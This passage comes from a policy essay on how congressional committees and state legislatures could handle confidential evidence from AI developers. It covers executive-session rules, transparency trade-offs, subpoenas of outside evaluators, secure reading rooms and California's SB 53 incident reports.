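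Warner's remark about classified systems suggests that legislators can misunderstand technical results, though outsiders don't know whether he was wrong. Developers could also cite this risk to justify secrecy, but it is a better argument for written evidence and expert staff, because a legislator who can check the document is less likely to repeat a mistake.

Transparency advocates have the opposite worry, that special rules would make secrecy normal for unclassified information. Legislators who learn about a dangerous product can usually warn the public. But if they learn about it in executive session, House committee rules can prevent them from ever discussing it without permission. A company could exploit this by offering embarrassing evidence only in executive session.

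This seems to be the strongest argument against extending the current House rules unchanged. Restrictions that expire would help, as would a rule that most pages of a report stay outside executive session. Before accepting the evidence, the committee could also promise to publish a summary. A company might then refuse to cooperate, and the committee would have to decide whether the evidence was worth a subpoena and a possible court fight.

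Unlike committees, outside evaluators cannot issue subpoenas, and the November redactions show how much evidence a company can keep out of evaluators' reports. Others may still prefer to rely on evaluators, who understand the tests better and publish what they find, but committees can also question evaluators directly. An evaluator's confidentiality agreement would probably not excuse it from answering a subpoena, although a company might give less access to evaluators it thought likely to be subpoenaed.

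### Committees and states without secure facilities

Many committees that handle AI bills have less experience with restricted documents than the intelligence committees do, and may have no secure facility of their own, no registry and no written procedure for sharing sensitive evidence with colleagues.

The law does not require a certified facility for unclassified evidence, so these committees could start with a locked room, an offline computer and a few published rules. A shared room would probably be cheaper than one for each committee. The House and Senate security offices, which already set storage standards for their chambers, could run the room, but they would need technical staff to help legislators with the logs.

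State legislatures also pass AI laws, but most have smaller staffs than Congress and no routine access to federal classified information. Some may have to release documents under state public records laws, which could make a developer reluctant to provide anything voluntarily.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, lets state officials send developers' reports of critical safety incidents to the legislature after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law exempts those reports from the state's public records law, but legislators would still need rules for storing them and sharing them with colleagues.
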